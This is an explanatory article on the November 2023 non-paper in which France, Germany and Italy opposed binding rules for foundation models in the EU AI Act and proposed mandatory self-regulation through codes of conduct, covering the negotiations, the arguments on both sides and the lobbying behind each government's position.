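# The French, German and Italian non-paper of November 2023 on foundation models in the EU AI Act

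## How the AI Act came to cover foundation models, and why talks broke down in November 2023

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and the European Parliament and the member states adopted it in 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. It bans a few uses of AI and puts strict duties on some others. It also covers foundation models, which are large models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, trained on broad data that other companies can adapt to many tasks. In November 2023, weeks before the negotiators hoped to finish, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for these models. They proposed self-regulation through codes of conduct instead, in a non-paper. A non-paper is an informal position document that governments circulate in EU negotiations, and it has no legal force. The dispute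 halted the talks on foundation models and put the whole law in doubt for some weeks.

### A law about uses

The Commission sorted AI systems by how people use them. According to the US Library of Congress's summary, *European Union* (2021), the proposal of 21 April 2021 would ban certain harmful practices and set mandatory requirements for high-risk systems. Some low-risk systems would face only transparency rules, or could follow the high-risk rules voluntarily. Software that ranks job applicants is high-risk, while a spam filter that uses much the same statistics is not. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024) reports that the Commission expected no more than 5 to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk, and used that estimate to answer critics who feared overregulation of a young market.

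A foundation model fits this scheme badly because its developer does not decide what it is used for. One customer may use it to draft birthday messages and another to screen job applications. The 2021 proposal barely addressed this. A recital (the explanatory part of an EU law) mentioned suppliers of pre-trained models alongside sellers of software tools and network services, and the Commission expected them only to cooperate "as appropriate" with the companies that built and used the finished systems. Kutterer attributes this to the technology of the time, explaining that the Commission had in mind narrow models, such as image or text classifiers, and assumed that anyone who built a high-risk system with one would get the necessary information from the supplier.

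A Commission proposal becomes law only if the European Parliament, which EU citizens elect, and the Council of the EU, where ministers of the 27 member states sit, adopt the same text. Each first adopts its own position, and they then negotiate a common text in trilogues, closed meetings in which the Commission also takes part. Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache led Parliament's team on the AI Act as co-rapporteurs, the members responsible for guiding a bill through Parliament. Spain negotiated for the Council because it held the six-month presidency in the second half of 2023. The presidency works from a mandate given by the member states' ambassadors in Brussels, who meet in the Permanent Representatives Committee, and it has to go back to them if it wants to concede more. Between the political rounds, staff from the three institutions prepare the wording in technical trilogues.

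### Two answers to the same gap

The Council changed its mind more than once before it had a position. Slovenia, which held the presidency in late 2021, wanted general-purpose AI outside the law. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, duties would have arisen under the Slovenian text only once someone marketed or used such a system for a specific application that the law covered. The French presidency of early 2022 reversed this. It wrote a new title for general-purpose AI systems, which applied some of the high-risk duties to systems that might be put to high-risk uses. That approach seems somewhat at odds with what France argued eighteen months later.

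The Czech presidency then brought the governments to a common position, which they adopted unanimously on 6 December 2022. According to the Council of the EU's press release *Council of EU* (2022), certain high-risk requirements would apply to general-purpose systems that could serve high-risk purposes. The Commission would specify how in an implementing act (secondary legislation), after a consultation and impact assessment. Kutterer interprets this postponement as a way to avoid a clash, since the governments' views on the matter were already diverging. She also points out that a provider could escape the rules by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of use.

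OpenAI had released ChatGPT only days before that vote. Parliament was slower with the file, which in this case helped it, because its members could still react. On 14 June 2023 they adopted their position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, as the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* records. The full text is on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, and its new Article 28b dealt with foundation models directly. Before putting one on the market, the provider would have to:

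- identify and reduce the risks that it could reasonably foresee, whether to people's health, safety and basic rights or to the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document whatever risks remained;
- train only on datasets under suitable governance, with checks for bias;
- reach appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity, and test for them with independent experts;
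- write technical documentation for the companies building on the model, and keep it available to authorities for ten years;
- run a quality management system, limit energy use and register the model in an EU database.

Providers of generative models would also have to build in safeguards against illegal content and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data. All these obligations would apply whether the provider sold the model alone, embedded it in a product or gave it away under an open-source licence. Article 28b had no size threshold, so a start-up with a modest model would have the same obligations as OpenAI.

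The Council wanted to regulate general-purpose systems when they could be put to a high-risk use, while Parliament wanted to regulate the underlying models regardless of how they were used.

### The tiered plan of October 2023

Three trilogues between June and early October dealt with easier chapters, though at the third, in Strasbourg, negotiators failed to settle how to classify high-risk systems. On 17 October, the Spanish presidency sent the ambassadors a note for the fourth trilogue, on 24 October. The note, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), set out "potential landing zones" for a deal. On foundation models, it proposed keeping the Council's approach to systems and adding layered duties for models. It relied heavily on red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses.

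| Group | Trigger | Main duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All foundation models | The model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks | Document the model and its training, including internal red-teaming; evaluate it with standard benchmarks; inform the companies that build on it and let them test it |
| "Very capable" foundation models | Training compute above a threshold | The duties above, plus external red-teaming by vetted testers, a system for assessing and mitigating risks, and regular compliance checks by independent auditors or researchers |
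| General-purpose AI systems "at scale" | 10,000 registered business users or 45 million registered end users (both figures still in brackets) | External red-teaming by vetted testers; a system for assessing and mitigating risks |

The middle row caused most of the later trouble. By "very capable" the presidency meant models whose abilities go beyond the state of the art and may not yet be fully understood. Since no one could measure that directly, the presidency used a proxy, the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The note gave no figure, only the idea of setting a threshold at the level expected of the best models of 2024 and 2025. Kutterer reports that the negotiators considered values from 10^21 to 10^26 FLOP, a hundred-thousand-fold range.

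A model above the threshold would be presumed very capable. Its provider would have to notify a new AI Office inside the Commission, and could use the same notification to argue that the model was not very capable. In exceptional cases the Office could also classify a model below the threshold as very capable, for instance after a warning from scientists. The presidency acknowledged that the proxy was weak, since it rested on very recent research into language models alone, and wanted the Commission to be able to replace it later.

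In the note, the presidency also proposed closing the loophole in the Council's 2022 text by requiring providers that ruled out high-risk uses to detect and prevent them as well. The AI Office would enforce the rules for models centrally, and its powers would include suspending a model as a last resort.

The note also proposed a voluntary code of conduct, which providers of very capable models would draw up together in a forum under the AI Office. The Commission would endorse the code, and the Office could monitor whether providers kept to it. The code was meant to help companies carry out a binding duty to assess and mitigate risks while methods for doing so were immature. A month later the three governments proposed a code in place of that duty, so the two sides disagreed over whether a code should be backed by law.

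### The consensus of 24 October

For a while the plan seemed to work. Gulf News reported in October that negotiators backed extra constraints on the largest systems, modelled on the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which keeps its strictest controls for the biggest companies. After the trilogue of 24 October, *Proposed AI Act negotiations enter final stages* (2023), from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), reported general guidance on foundation models and a firm deal on classifying high-risk systems. The law firm DLA Piper, in *EU AI Act update* (2023), also had the impression that the parties were close to agreement on tiers. This was a concession by Parliament, which gave up the idea of one full set of duties for every foundation model.

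The consensus was thin, however. In its note of 17 October, the presidency listed foundation models under topics for political guidance, separately from the topics on which it sought agreement, and attached no draft articles. It asked governments only for "early feedback". The wording and the accompanying new mandate were to come before 6 December. The presidency did write that it had consulted the delegations between 4 and 12 October and had addressed all their concerns, which looks optimistic in hindsight. There was opposition from industry too. Google (2023) wanted the "at scale" tier removed and considered thresholds for compute or user numbers unsuitable.

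### From the Spanish draft to the walk-out, 5 to 10 November

On 5 November, the presidency presented draft wording for the obligations. According to Taylor Wessing, every provider of a foundation model would have to provide technical documentation on the model's performance and limits, and prove that it respected copyright law. Providers of the most powerful models, now labelled "high-impact", would also have to register them in the EU's public database, assess their systemic risks and submit to audits. The draft left the definition of "high-impact" to the Commission, which would set it in secondary legislation within 18 months of the law's entry into force.

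A companion proposal on enforcement followed on 7 November. According to the law firm Akin's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023), the Commission alone would investigate and enforce certain duties on foundation models. It could demand access to a model, use internal or external red teams against high-impact models, and order compliance or impose sanctions if it found a violation.

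Parliament's co-rapporteurs sent their reaction to colleagues on 8 November. They agreed with the presidency that there should be tiers, but disagreed about who should define the upper one. They wanted its criteria in the law itself, arguing that legislators should make so important a decision themselves. DLA Piper lists the criteria under discussion as the size of the training data, the number of parameters, the computing resources and the results on performance benchmarks. The Commission would still work out how to measure these and adjust the thresholds as the technology developed.

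At a meeting of the Council's working party on telecommunications on 9 November, several governments objected to having the line at all. Officials from the member states go through texts in this working party before the ambassadors see them. In *AI Act, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models*, a report for the news service Agence Europe, Mangin names France and Germany among the opponents. Taylor Wessing and DLA Piper, writing later that month, add Italy.

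They argued that the AI Act regulates according to the risk of a use, so duties should depend on what a system does, and that a special regime for models would amount to "regulation within regulation". They also argued, as European developers were telling their governments, that the rules would hold back companies such as France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha just as those companies were trying to catch up with American rivals.

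The legal objection had some basis in the text. *Artificial intelligence act* (Madiega, 2023), a briefing from Parliament's own research service, describes the proposal as a framework that "focuses on the specific utilisation of AI systems and associated risks". The objection is strongest against Article 28b, where the duties were the same for every model. It is weaker against the tiered plan, where the heavier duties did depend on risk, though the drafters located that risk in the model's capabilities. Kutterer takes this view of the December deal, arguing that systemic risks are by nature not tied to one application, so a category for them widens the risk-based approach without abandoning it. She concedes that nobody had a settled method for determining which capabilities bring which risks, and that is a problem for a law that infers risk from a compute figure. The upper tier would have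 covered mostly non-European companies, at least at first, so the economic objection applies mainly to the basic duties, which Mistral and Aleph Alpha would have owed in any case.

A technical trilogue on foundation models and general-purpose AI was scheduled for the next day, Friday 10 November. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported on 13 November that Parliament's representatives left the room together because the Spanish presidency had no clear mandate to negotiate. Taylor Wessing adds that they reportedly ended the meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss. Kai Zenner, adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, told IAPP the following Wednesday that when he left the room, he would have put the chance of the law passing at "maybe 0% or 10%". The wider talks continued, with technical meetings from 14 November, while Spain discussed foundation models directly with the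 reluctant governments.

### How three governments could stall the law

The Council adopts most EU laws, including the AI Act, by qualified majority. The Council of the EU's *Qualified majority* gives the two conditions: at least 55% of member states (15 of 27) must vote in favour, and they must represent at least 65% of the EU's population. Opponents can therefore block a law if they represent more than 35% of the population. To stop a few large states from blocking everything, a blocking minority must also include at least four members, so three states cannot block a law on their own, however large their populations.

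*Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2022/2518* (2022) set the population shares for votes in 2023 at 18.59% for Germany, 15.16% for France and 13.32% for Italy, or 47.07% together. The other 24 states had 52.93%, about twelve points short of the 65% they would normally need to pass the law. Even so, the three could not have blocked it alone. They needed a fourth state, which could have been as small as Malta, with 0.12%. That state could have abstained instead of voting no, because an abstention counts as a vote against. Without Italy, Germany and France had 33.75% and would have needed two more states with a little over 1.25% between them, such as Denmark and Malta.

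Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) judged on 21 November that no qualified majority for binding rules was in sight, and thus assumed, strictly speaking, that at least one more government would join the opposition or abstain. The assumption was fair, since Mangin had written of "several" opponents and a presidency has little reason to force a vote against the three largest member states when it can keep negotiating. In practice, the opposition took effect before any vote, because Spain could not offer Parliament a text for which it had no mandate. Parliament would not accept a law without rules for foundation models. The negotiators could not easily set the issue aside either. Tudorache told IAPP that it was interlinked with the two other open disputes, over police use of biometric identification and how much enforcement to centralise, and that they had to solve all three in parallel.

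Delay put the Act at risk because Europeans would elect a new Parliament in June 2024, and the old one had to approve the final text before it dissolved. Kutterer gives 25 April as the last possible session. Lawyers, translators and ambassadors needed time before that. Belgium would take over the presidency in January, and DLA Piper warned that without a deal in December it would have only a few weeks for a very large file. There might not be enough time left to rethink the rules for foundation models from scratch. Tudorache said Parliament regarded the trilogue of 6 December as "the last date" and had reserved the whole day for it and, if necessary, the night. By then Zenner had raised his estimate to even odds.

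## What the non-paper proposed, and the objections to it

The three governments circulated their alternative on 18 November 2023, eight days after Parliament's team walked out, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. France, Germany and Italy's *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* is about two pages of short statements in somewhat rough English, with no draft articles. The governments welcome the AI Act and Spain's search for a compromise, but reject most of Spain's proposals for foundation models.

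### Models, systems and "un-tested norms"

The governments' argument depends on a distinction between models and general-purpose AI systems. A model is the trained network, and a general-purpose AI system is a usable product that runs on one. Meyer (2023), in *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, uses OpenAI as an example: the law would cover the ChatGPT app but not GPT-4, the model that powers it. The governments justify this by saying that the risks lie "in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself".

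The non-paper opposes "un-tested norms" for foundation models and suggests relying "in the meantime" on "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". It does not identify those norms, but they probably include the October plan's outside red-teaming, independent audits and compute threshold, which were all still immature. However, nobody had tested a mandatory code for foundation models either.

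The governments name two voluntary precedents for the codes. One is the Hiroshima process of the G7, the group of large industrial democracies to which all three countries belong. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* lists eleven actions. Developers should, for example, have independent outsiders test their systems, check whether a system could help someone build a chemical or biological weapon, protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and publish transparency reports.

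The G7 code is an awkward precedent for the non-paper, because a model card corresponds roughly to just one of the code's eleven actions, the transparency reports. The G7 also addressed the code to developers of "the most advanced AI systems", which amounts to a tier, and asked them to follow it while governments worked on more lasting rules. DIHK, the umbrella body of the German chambers of commerce, wrote that the code should not replace important transparency requirements, which must also apply to foundation models.

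The other precedent is Article 69 of the Commission's 2021 draft. As Clarke (2021) quotes it, the Commission and the member states were to encourage codes of conduct for the "voluntary application" of the draft's high-risk requirements to other AI systems. A maker of spam filters, for example, could choose to follow the rules for high-risk systems such as recruitment software. Clarke called these provisions "empty". Because the provisions were voluntary and covered systems, the governments would have had to make them mandatory and adapt them to models.

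### From the model card to a possible sanction

Under the proposal, developers would have to write a model card for every foundation model and make it available. This is the only part of the scheme that the governments call mandatory. The card would have to explain how the model works, what it can do and its limits, and address "some level of transparency and security". The governments wanted the card to follow best practice among developers. Their examples of what it could include are the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), the intended use and potential limitations, the results of bias studies, and red-teaming for security.

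The three governments present these examples as existing industry practice. This was only partly true, since OpenAI had declined to disclose the size of GPT-4 in March 2023. The examples also omit training data, although Parliament wanted providers of generative models to summarise the copyrighted material they had used. Netzwerk Autorenrechte, a network of 15 authors' and translators' organisations, objected in its appeal *European cultural communities call for human-centric and culture-friendly AI regulation* that the governments were abandoning an earlier consensus on transparency and liability.

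The non-paper said an AI governance body "could" write guidelines and check how developers apply the cards. Companies would have an easy way to report breaches of the code to this body, which should publish suspected violations. No sanctions would apply at first. The EU could set up a sanction system after an observation period, but only if developers had repeatedly broken the transparency requirements in that time without correcting the breaches. An analysis and impact assessment of those failures would also have to come first.

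Suppose a developer finds that its model rates identical CVs lower when the applicant's name sounds foreign, and leaves its bias studies off the model card. This might not be a breach, because bias studies are only an example of what a card might contain. If the code did require them, a recruitment company considering the model might notice the gap and report it to the governance body, if there was one. The body would then publish the suspected violation.

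The developer might add the studies to avoid bad publicity, and the scheme would then have worked. If it did nothing, it could keep selling the model without paying a fine. The EU would begin the analysis that might lead to penalties only after further breaches had gone uncorrected during the observation period, and those penalties could hardly apply to an omission made before they existed. The recruitment company, by contrast, would face the AI Act's binding rules for high-risk systems.

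### What "mandatory" meant

The non-paper does not specify how long the observation period would last, how many breaches would count as repeated, who would write the code, or whether a developer could refuse to sign it. The condition for sanctions mentions only transparency, so a developer that published an accurate model card for an insecure model would apparently never meet that condition.

Readers filled these gaps in different ways. Euronews' *EU AI Act*, a report by the news agency Reuters, describes the commitments as voluntary but binding on companies that sign up. In lecture slides from December, the German law professor Schwartmann (2023) lists three components: a code of conduct, a statutory duty to provide model cards, and checks on whether developers keep to the code. Bitkom's *Europa vor entscheidender Weichenstellung bei Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2023), a statement from the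 German digital industry association, rejects the idea that mandatory self-regulation means no rules. Bitkom expected companies, researchers and civil society to develop standards together, and thought these could be very specific.

Bareis (2023), a researcher at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, asked in *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* how a rule could be mandatory without any enforcement or sanctions, and called the proposal a declaration of lofty principles that nobody outside the companies would check. That goes a little too far, since the governments did foresee a body that could check the cards. But they wrote only that it "could", and they made sanctions depend on several later decisions. Schwartmann's reading is probably the closest to the text, and even on that reading a developer could ignore its legal duty for years and suffer only damage to its reputation.

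### The case against two tiers

The non-paper opposes tiers in a single sentence and gives no reason. According to the Reuters report, the governments argued that a code binding only the major providers, most of them American, would seem to favour smaller European firms but could reduce trust in them and lose them customers. They therefore wanted the same rules of conduct and transparency to bind everyone. A bank, for example, might prefer an American model covered by EU rules to a European model that was not.

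This argument does not fit the plans under negotiation. Reuters attributes to Parliament the idea of a code for only the major providers, but Parliament's June text covered every provider. The October plan would have exempted smaller developers only from the heavier duties, which they could have followed voluntarily if customers cared. In any case, a worry about unequal treatment is a reason to give everyone the same rules, and those rules could just as well be legal obligations.

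Industry groups had a better objection, that nobody could sensibly draw the line between two tiers of models. Table.Media reported on 17 November, the day before the non-paper circulated, that the German and French industry federations, BDI and MEDEF, had written to the negotiators to oppose the two tiers. Bitkom's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023) argues that a model's size is no measure of its risk. DIGITALEUROPE's *Let's give AI in Europe a fighting chance* (2023), a statement by 33 digital industry bodies, argues that nobody can measure whether a model is "very capable" or "high-impact".

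They had a point, because a small model can do serious damage in a hospital that uses it carelessly, while a huge one may only be used to write advertising copy. This is an argument against using training compute to measure risk, but it does not show that the most capable models bring no additional risks.

The Mozilla Foundation, which campaigns for an open internet, suggested keeping the tiers and dealing separately with the burden on small firms. Under its proposal, a small company or research non-profit that released an advanced open-source model could apply for a waiver from some obligations, partly because outsiders can inspect such models more easily.

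### Regulating uses or regulating models

Two days before the governments circulated the non-paper, Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral, made a version of their main argument in a statement that Willison (2023) reproduces. Mensch compared foundation models to the programming language C. People can write malware in C, but governments ban the malware and strengthen networks rather than regulate the language. Mensch argued that a foundation model is likewise an engine without a specific use, and gives people a more abstract way to program a computer. Schwartmann's slides contain a blunter version, that the maker of a hammer is not responsible when someone commits murder with it. Bitkom also considered an effective risk assessment at the model level impossible, because providers cannot foresee all the uses of their models.

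The comparison with C is weakest when something goes wrong. A C program does what its programmer wrote, so the programmer can usually correct it. If a foundation model underrates certain job applicants or repeats personal data from its training set, a company that builds on it can filter the output or change supplier, but often cannot retrain the model. The Mozilla Foundation's main point was that some risks come from the context of use, but others are inherent in the model, and smaller firms might be unable to fix those even if the law required it.

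Some harm also occurs before anyone uses the model. TIME's *E.U.'s AI Regulation Could Be Softened After Pushback From Biggest Members* cites a report by the AI Now Institute, a US research organisation, which gives the example of developers who violate people's privacy when they collect training data. A law that regulated only how models are used would not address this, although data protection law might.

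Bareis argued that the proposal would shift all compliance and liability costs from the biggest AI companies to thousands of smaller firms and public agencies that adapt their models. Some of the governments' allies shared this worry. The German AI Association (2023), which represents more than 400 companies, agreed with the governments that the law should focus on applications. But it warned that companies using models for high-risk purposes would need costly technical fixes and face liability they could not manage if developers did not provide sufficient documentation. It expected this to favour developers that could afford to promise their customers legal protection, which European start-ups probably could not.

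For its main cost figure, DIGITALEUROPE cites a study for the Commission to show that a firm with 50 employees could pay well over €300,000 to bring a single AI product to market under the Act. It argues from this for lighter rules on foundation models, but the figure is the cost of bringing a product to market, which the non-paper would not have reduced. How much of the burden shifted from model developers to firms like this one would depend largely on the model cards. Good cards would save such a firm a lot of testing, but the three governments proposed no immediate penalty for bad ones.

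The governments did not fully believe that risk lies only in applications. They wanted the codes of conduct to protect foundation models against abuse, and the model cards to report on bias and red-teaming. A developer can test for bias and potential abuse before anyone has chosen a use for the model. Bitkom's difficulty is real, but Parliament had asked providers to deal only with risks they could reasonably foresee. The principle that risk lies in applications works for risks that depend on context, such as those of a chatbot that ranks job applicants, but fails for faults that arise in training. Even so, Parliament's long list of duties was not necessarily the right answer to those faults.

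### Reactions in November and early December

Parliament's response was hostile. "This is a declaration of war," an official told Euractiv (2023) anonymously. *The new EU AI Act is under threat from lobbyists* (Davies, 2023) reports a comparison, passed on by the campaign group Control AI, between the proposal and a climate law that excludes oil companies. Axel Voss, a centre-right German member, made a more useful objection. According to Meyer, Voss wrote that Parliament could not accept the proposal, and that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information duties, which Parliament was already asking for. If the governments really wanted developers to do these things, it was hard to see why they objected to a law that required them.

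Two letters from experts followed within days. The first, dated 26 November and addressed to Emmanuel Macron, Giorgia Meloni and Olaf Scholz, was the AI4People Institute's *Urging the Approval of the EU AI Act* (2023). Its signatories, including the philosopher Luciano Floridi, considered codes of conduct insufficient "even when mandatory". They argued that such codes reward companies that gamble on doing little and disadvantage those that invest in compliance, and that it was unclear who would monitor the codes. They also feared a patchwork of standards if each company or sector wrote its own, which was a fair concern because the governments wrote of "codes" in the plural. AI experts sent the second letter to the German government on 28 November. Bareis quotes its warning that if the negotiators dropped foundation models from the AI Act, a weakened or failed Act would count as "a historic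 failure".

Agnès Callamard, the secretary general of Amnesty International, accused technology companies of using a "false dichotomy" between innovation and regulation to avoid accountability. ANSA's *France, Germany, Italy must not undermine AI Act* (2023) reports that she called on the three governments to stop delaying the talks. The German data protection authorities also opposed self-regulation, Table.Media reported on 30 November. Control AI published a YouGov poll of 1,000 people in France, Germany, Italy and Spain. More than two-thirds supported regulating foundation models, Davies reports. A campaign group commissioned the poll, and few respondents can have known the details of the dispute.

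On the other side, DOT Europe and five other technology associations, whose members include international companies, issued a joint statement on 27 November. They too wanted the Act to regulate uses, and argued that the criteria for "highly capable" or "high impact" models had no clear link to the risk of the finished system. They also opposed new copyright requirements, which had not undergone an impact assessment.

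These associations did, however, want the AI Act to formalise a mechanism for developers to share information about a model's capabilities and limits with the companies that used it. Three days later, the German AI Association went further and supported a clearly defined list of minimum requirements for certain developers. Both groups still opposed an upper tier, but on basic documentation they were closer to Voss than they appeared in the public quarrel.

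## How each government justified its position, and what happened later

In the non-paper, the three governments asked for a law that fosters innovation and competition "so that European players can emerge" (reproduced in Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*). France and Germany each had a promising company in close touch with ministers, but Italy's reasons are harder to establish.

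### France

Emmanuel Macron was making the French argument months before the non-paper. In June 2023, according to the law firm Kramer Levin, he said the worst outcome would be for Europe to invest much less than the United States and China, fail to create leading companies, and "decide to start with regulation". On 17 November, the day before the governments circulated their paper, he told a start-up event in Paris by video that regulation should be "controlled, not punitive". According to AFP's *France's Macron warns against 'punitive' AI regulation* (2023), the event launched Kyutai, a non-profit AI laboratory whose founders included the billionaires Xavier Niel and Rodolphe Saadé. Both men also invested in Mistral's next funding round.

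Mistral had existed only since April and had 22 employees. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, reports that Mistral's representatives met the head of the Commission's digital department just over two months after the company was created. Macron also hosted Mistral and another start-up, Dust, for dinner at the Élysée. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that he had said something one week and seen "the highest instance of the state" make an announcement based on it the next.

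Mistral's main lobbyist was Cédric O, Macron's digital minister until 2022. He wrote that the planned rules would in effect ban European large language models. As minister, however, he had told a conference in New York in 2022 that "we need more regulation", even if Europe and the United States ended up with different rules. The French presidency also supported more regulation in its draft that year, so O and his former government changed their minds at roughly the same time.

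The arrival of ChatGPT and of French companies building similar models could explain both changes. But O also had a financial interest, because he owned shares in Mistral, which have reportedly earned him €23 million. France's transparency authority had barred him from lobbying his former colleagues in government, and some French senators criticised his conflict of interest. He and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, also sat on the government's advisory committee on generative AI, together with Google and Meta.

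France held out longest. On 4 December, Table.Media described the other governments, including Germany and Italy, as "somewhat more flexible". Macron remained critical after negotiators reached a deal on 8 December. In Toulouse three days later, he said it had been "a strange week", because Mistral had raised almost €400 million and the EU had agreed to regulate foundation models "much more than the others". He warned that Europe might end up regulating "things that we no longer produce or invent", according to Brussels Signal's *EU's AI regulation framework 'not a good idea', Macron says*. He noted that the British would not face these rules.

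The comparison was fair for Britain, but China had had binding rules for public generative AI services since August 2023. Some of the speech's sharpness may also have been personal, since French media took it partly as an attack on Thierry Breton, the French commissioner who had championed the law and had often clashed with Macron. French Tech Journal's *French Tech News* (2023) reports that Macron wanted the EU to evaluate the law regularly, and to reconsider it if the rules made Europe lose any "leaders or pioneers".

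### Germany

Germany settled its position late. In August 2023, the government told left-wing members of parliament that it was still examining what to require of generative AI. In that reply, *Die Positionen der Bundesregierung in der weiteren Verhandlung zur KI-Verordnung* (Bundestag, 2023), it rejected a blanket high-risk label for such systems and asked for proportionate rules that would not discourage developers in Europe.

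By the end of October, Germany's economy minister, Robert Habeck of the Greens, was calling for "innovation-friendly regulation on AI, including general purpose AI", with rules where its application created specific risks. When the non-paper appeared, the digital minister, Volker Wissing of the liberal FDP, went further, saying that Europe could reach "the top AI league worldwide" only if it regulated the uses of AI and not the technology itself, according to Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). Franziska Brantner, Habeck's state secretary, spoke more cautiously of balancing opportunities and risks. On her website, the joint position is described as an important step for the governing coalition too, which suggests that agreement within Germany had taken some work.

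The Bundestag's digital committee discussed the ministries' roles on 13 December (Bundestag, *Protokollauszug der 54. Sitzung*, 2023). Reinhard Brandl, an opposition member, complained that the committee had just discussed the AI Act with the economy and justice ministries, and that the digital ministry had played no part. Wissing called this a particularly bad example. He said he had personally proposed the G7 code of conduct, partly to prepare for the talks on the AI Act. That may be why the non-paper relied on the code.

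Wissing also told the committee that countries could control the security risks of AI only together, and that an international code would give companies the same conditions everywhere. This reasoning had little to do with protecting German companies. It is a serious argument for a global code, but a weaker one for going without a European law in the meantime, because the G7 code was voluntary.

Brantner told the same committee that Germany had never wanted to keep foundation models out of the law and only wanted smaller developers to comply through codes of practice. This account is generous, since the non-paper rejected tiers and proposed self-regulation for every model. She was particularly pleased that the deal exempted research and development. Her ministry had asked for something similar in November. According to Rinke (2023), in *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI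 regulation*, the ministry said that the state should not separately regulate models that were not yet in use or on the market.

The German company was Aleph Alpha, from Heidelberg, backed by SAP and Bosch. Its August 2023 entry in the Bundestag lobby register (2023) lists the AI Act among its lobbying subjects, and the chancellery, ministries and members of the government among its contacts. Corporate Europe Observatory counts 12 meetings that the company had between June and November 2023 with ministers and state secretaries, including Chancellor Olaf Scholz, Habeck and Wissing. In August, Aleph Alpha's founder, Jonas Andrulis, also met the whole government at the cabinet's retreat at Meseberg.

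In lobbying papers that the German group LobbyControl obtained, Aleph Alpha insisted that the law should regulate applications, not models. The German government later argued the same. The papers are good evidence that ministers heard the argument often and from someone they liked, but they don't show as clearly that ministers adopted it for that reason. German industry associations and Macron were making much the same argument, and it suited a coalition that included the FDP, which was generally sceptical of regulation.

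### Italy

Little is on the public record about Italy's reasons. The fullest source is the joint statement from a meeting in Rome on 30 October, where Adolfo Urso, the minister for enterprises, hosted Habeck and the French economy minister, Bruno Le Maire. *Italia, Germania e Francia rafforzano la cooperazione sull'intelligenza artificiale*, from the Italian Embassy in Paris, reproduces the statement. Urso said a technological revolution called for "new ideas, new approaches and new tools", and wanted governments to make AI policy "hand-in-hand with industry". He did not mention foundation models or say what was wrong with Spain's proposals, which were less than two weeks old.

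The meeting was mainly about industrial policy. Decode39's *Italy strengthens AI efforts with France and Germany* summarizes the ministers' plan as simpler rules, support for small companies, and investment. They also backed a European consortium to develop language technologies and foundation models, with easier access to computing capacity and data. No Italian company had a public role comparable to Mistral's or Aleph Alpha's.

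Brantner told the Bundestag committee that the ministers had decided in Rome to formulate a common position. The Rome statement and the non-paper share a passage in which the governments want to reduce "unnecessary administrative burdens on Companies" that would hinder Europe's ability to innovate. The available statements do not show whether Italy joined because it agreed with this general aim or because it valued the new three-way format, which Urso called "a winning formula".

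### What "competitiveness" meant

The competitiveness argument included several predictions, some more convincing than others. One was that compliance would cost young companies too much. Cédric O had helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies warned of "disproportionate compliance costs and disproportionate liability risks" for developers and users of foundation models. Another initiator was Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, whose venture fund, La Famiglia, invested in Mistral.

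This worry was reasonable about the uniform duties in Parliament's June 2023 text, but less so about the basic tier of Spain's plan. Stanford University researchers found that existing providers largely fell short of Parliament's duties, so complying would have taken real work. The governments did not estimate the cost of Spain's basic tier in the non-paper.

In Toulouse, Macron made a different complaint, that European companies would suffer more than their American rivals. A fixed cost is harder for a small company to bear, and a European start-up probably depends more on the European market. But the AI Act applies to anyone who puts a model on that market, wherever they are based. The heavier tier was also meant for the leading developers, who were mostly not European. When a member of the Bundestag committee asked which models were above the compute threshold in the December deal, Brantner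 named GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. A few months later, Corporate Europe Observatory counted only GPT-4. On either count, the extra duties would at first have burdened American companies.

If customers trust regulated providers more, as the governments had argued, the rules are partly an advantage for the companies that follow them. Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's vice-president for digital policy, made a similar argument in reply to Macron in January 2024, saying that the Act "creates predictability and legal certainty on the market" (ANSA, 2024).

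The third prediction was that money and people would leave. Bitkom warned that regulating foundation models could drive AI companies and experts abroad. Sayeedi (2023), in *Last minute national objections to the EU's AI Act are a mistake*, conceded that the French and German arguments looked sensible at first, since Europe was already far behind in AI investment. However, that gap had opened before any of the Act's duties applied. A developer that moved abroad would still have had to follow the rules unless it also gave up its European customers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, threatened to stop serving Europe in 2023 but soon withdrew the threat.

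### American companies and the same argument

American companies had lobbied along similar lines before the non-paper. According to minutes in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023), Microsoft told the Commission in March 2023 that regulation should focus on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology". OpenAI had said the same shortly before it released ChatGPT. In September, Google asked member states to regulate only the most capable foundation models, and only when they were used for high-risk purposes. Meta sent governments a 134-page table with its own wording for dozens of provisions. In a non-paper circulated in August, the US government also suggested that the experts who check foundation models need only be "sufficiently" independent.

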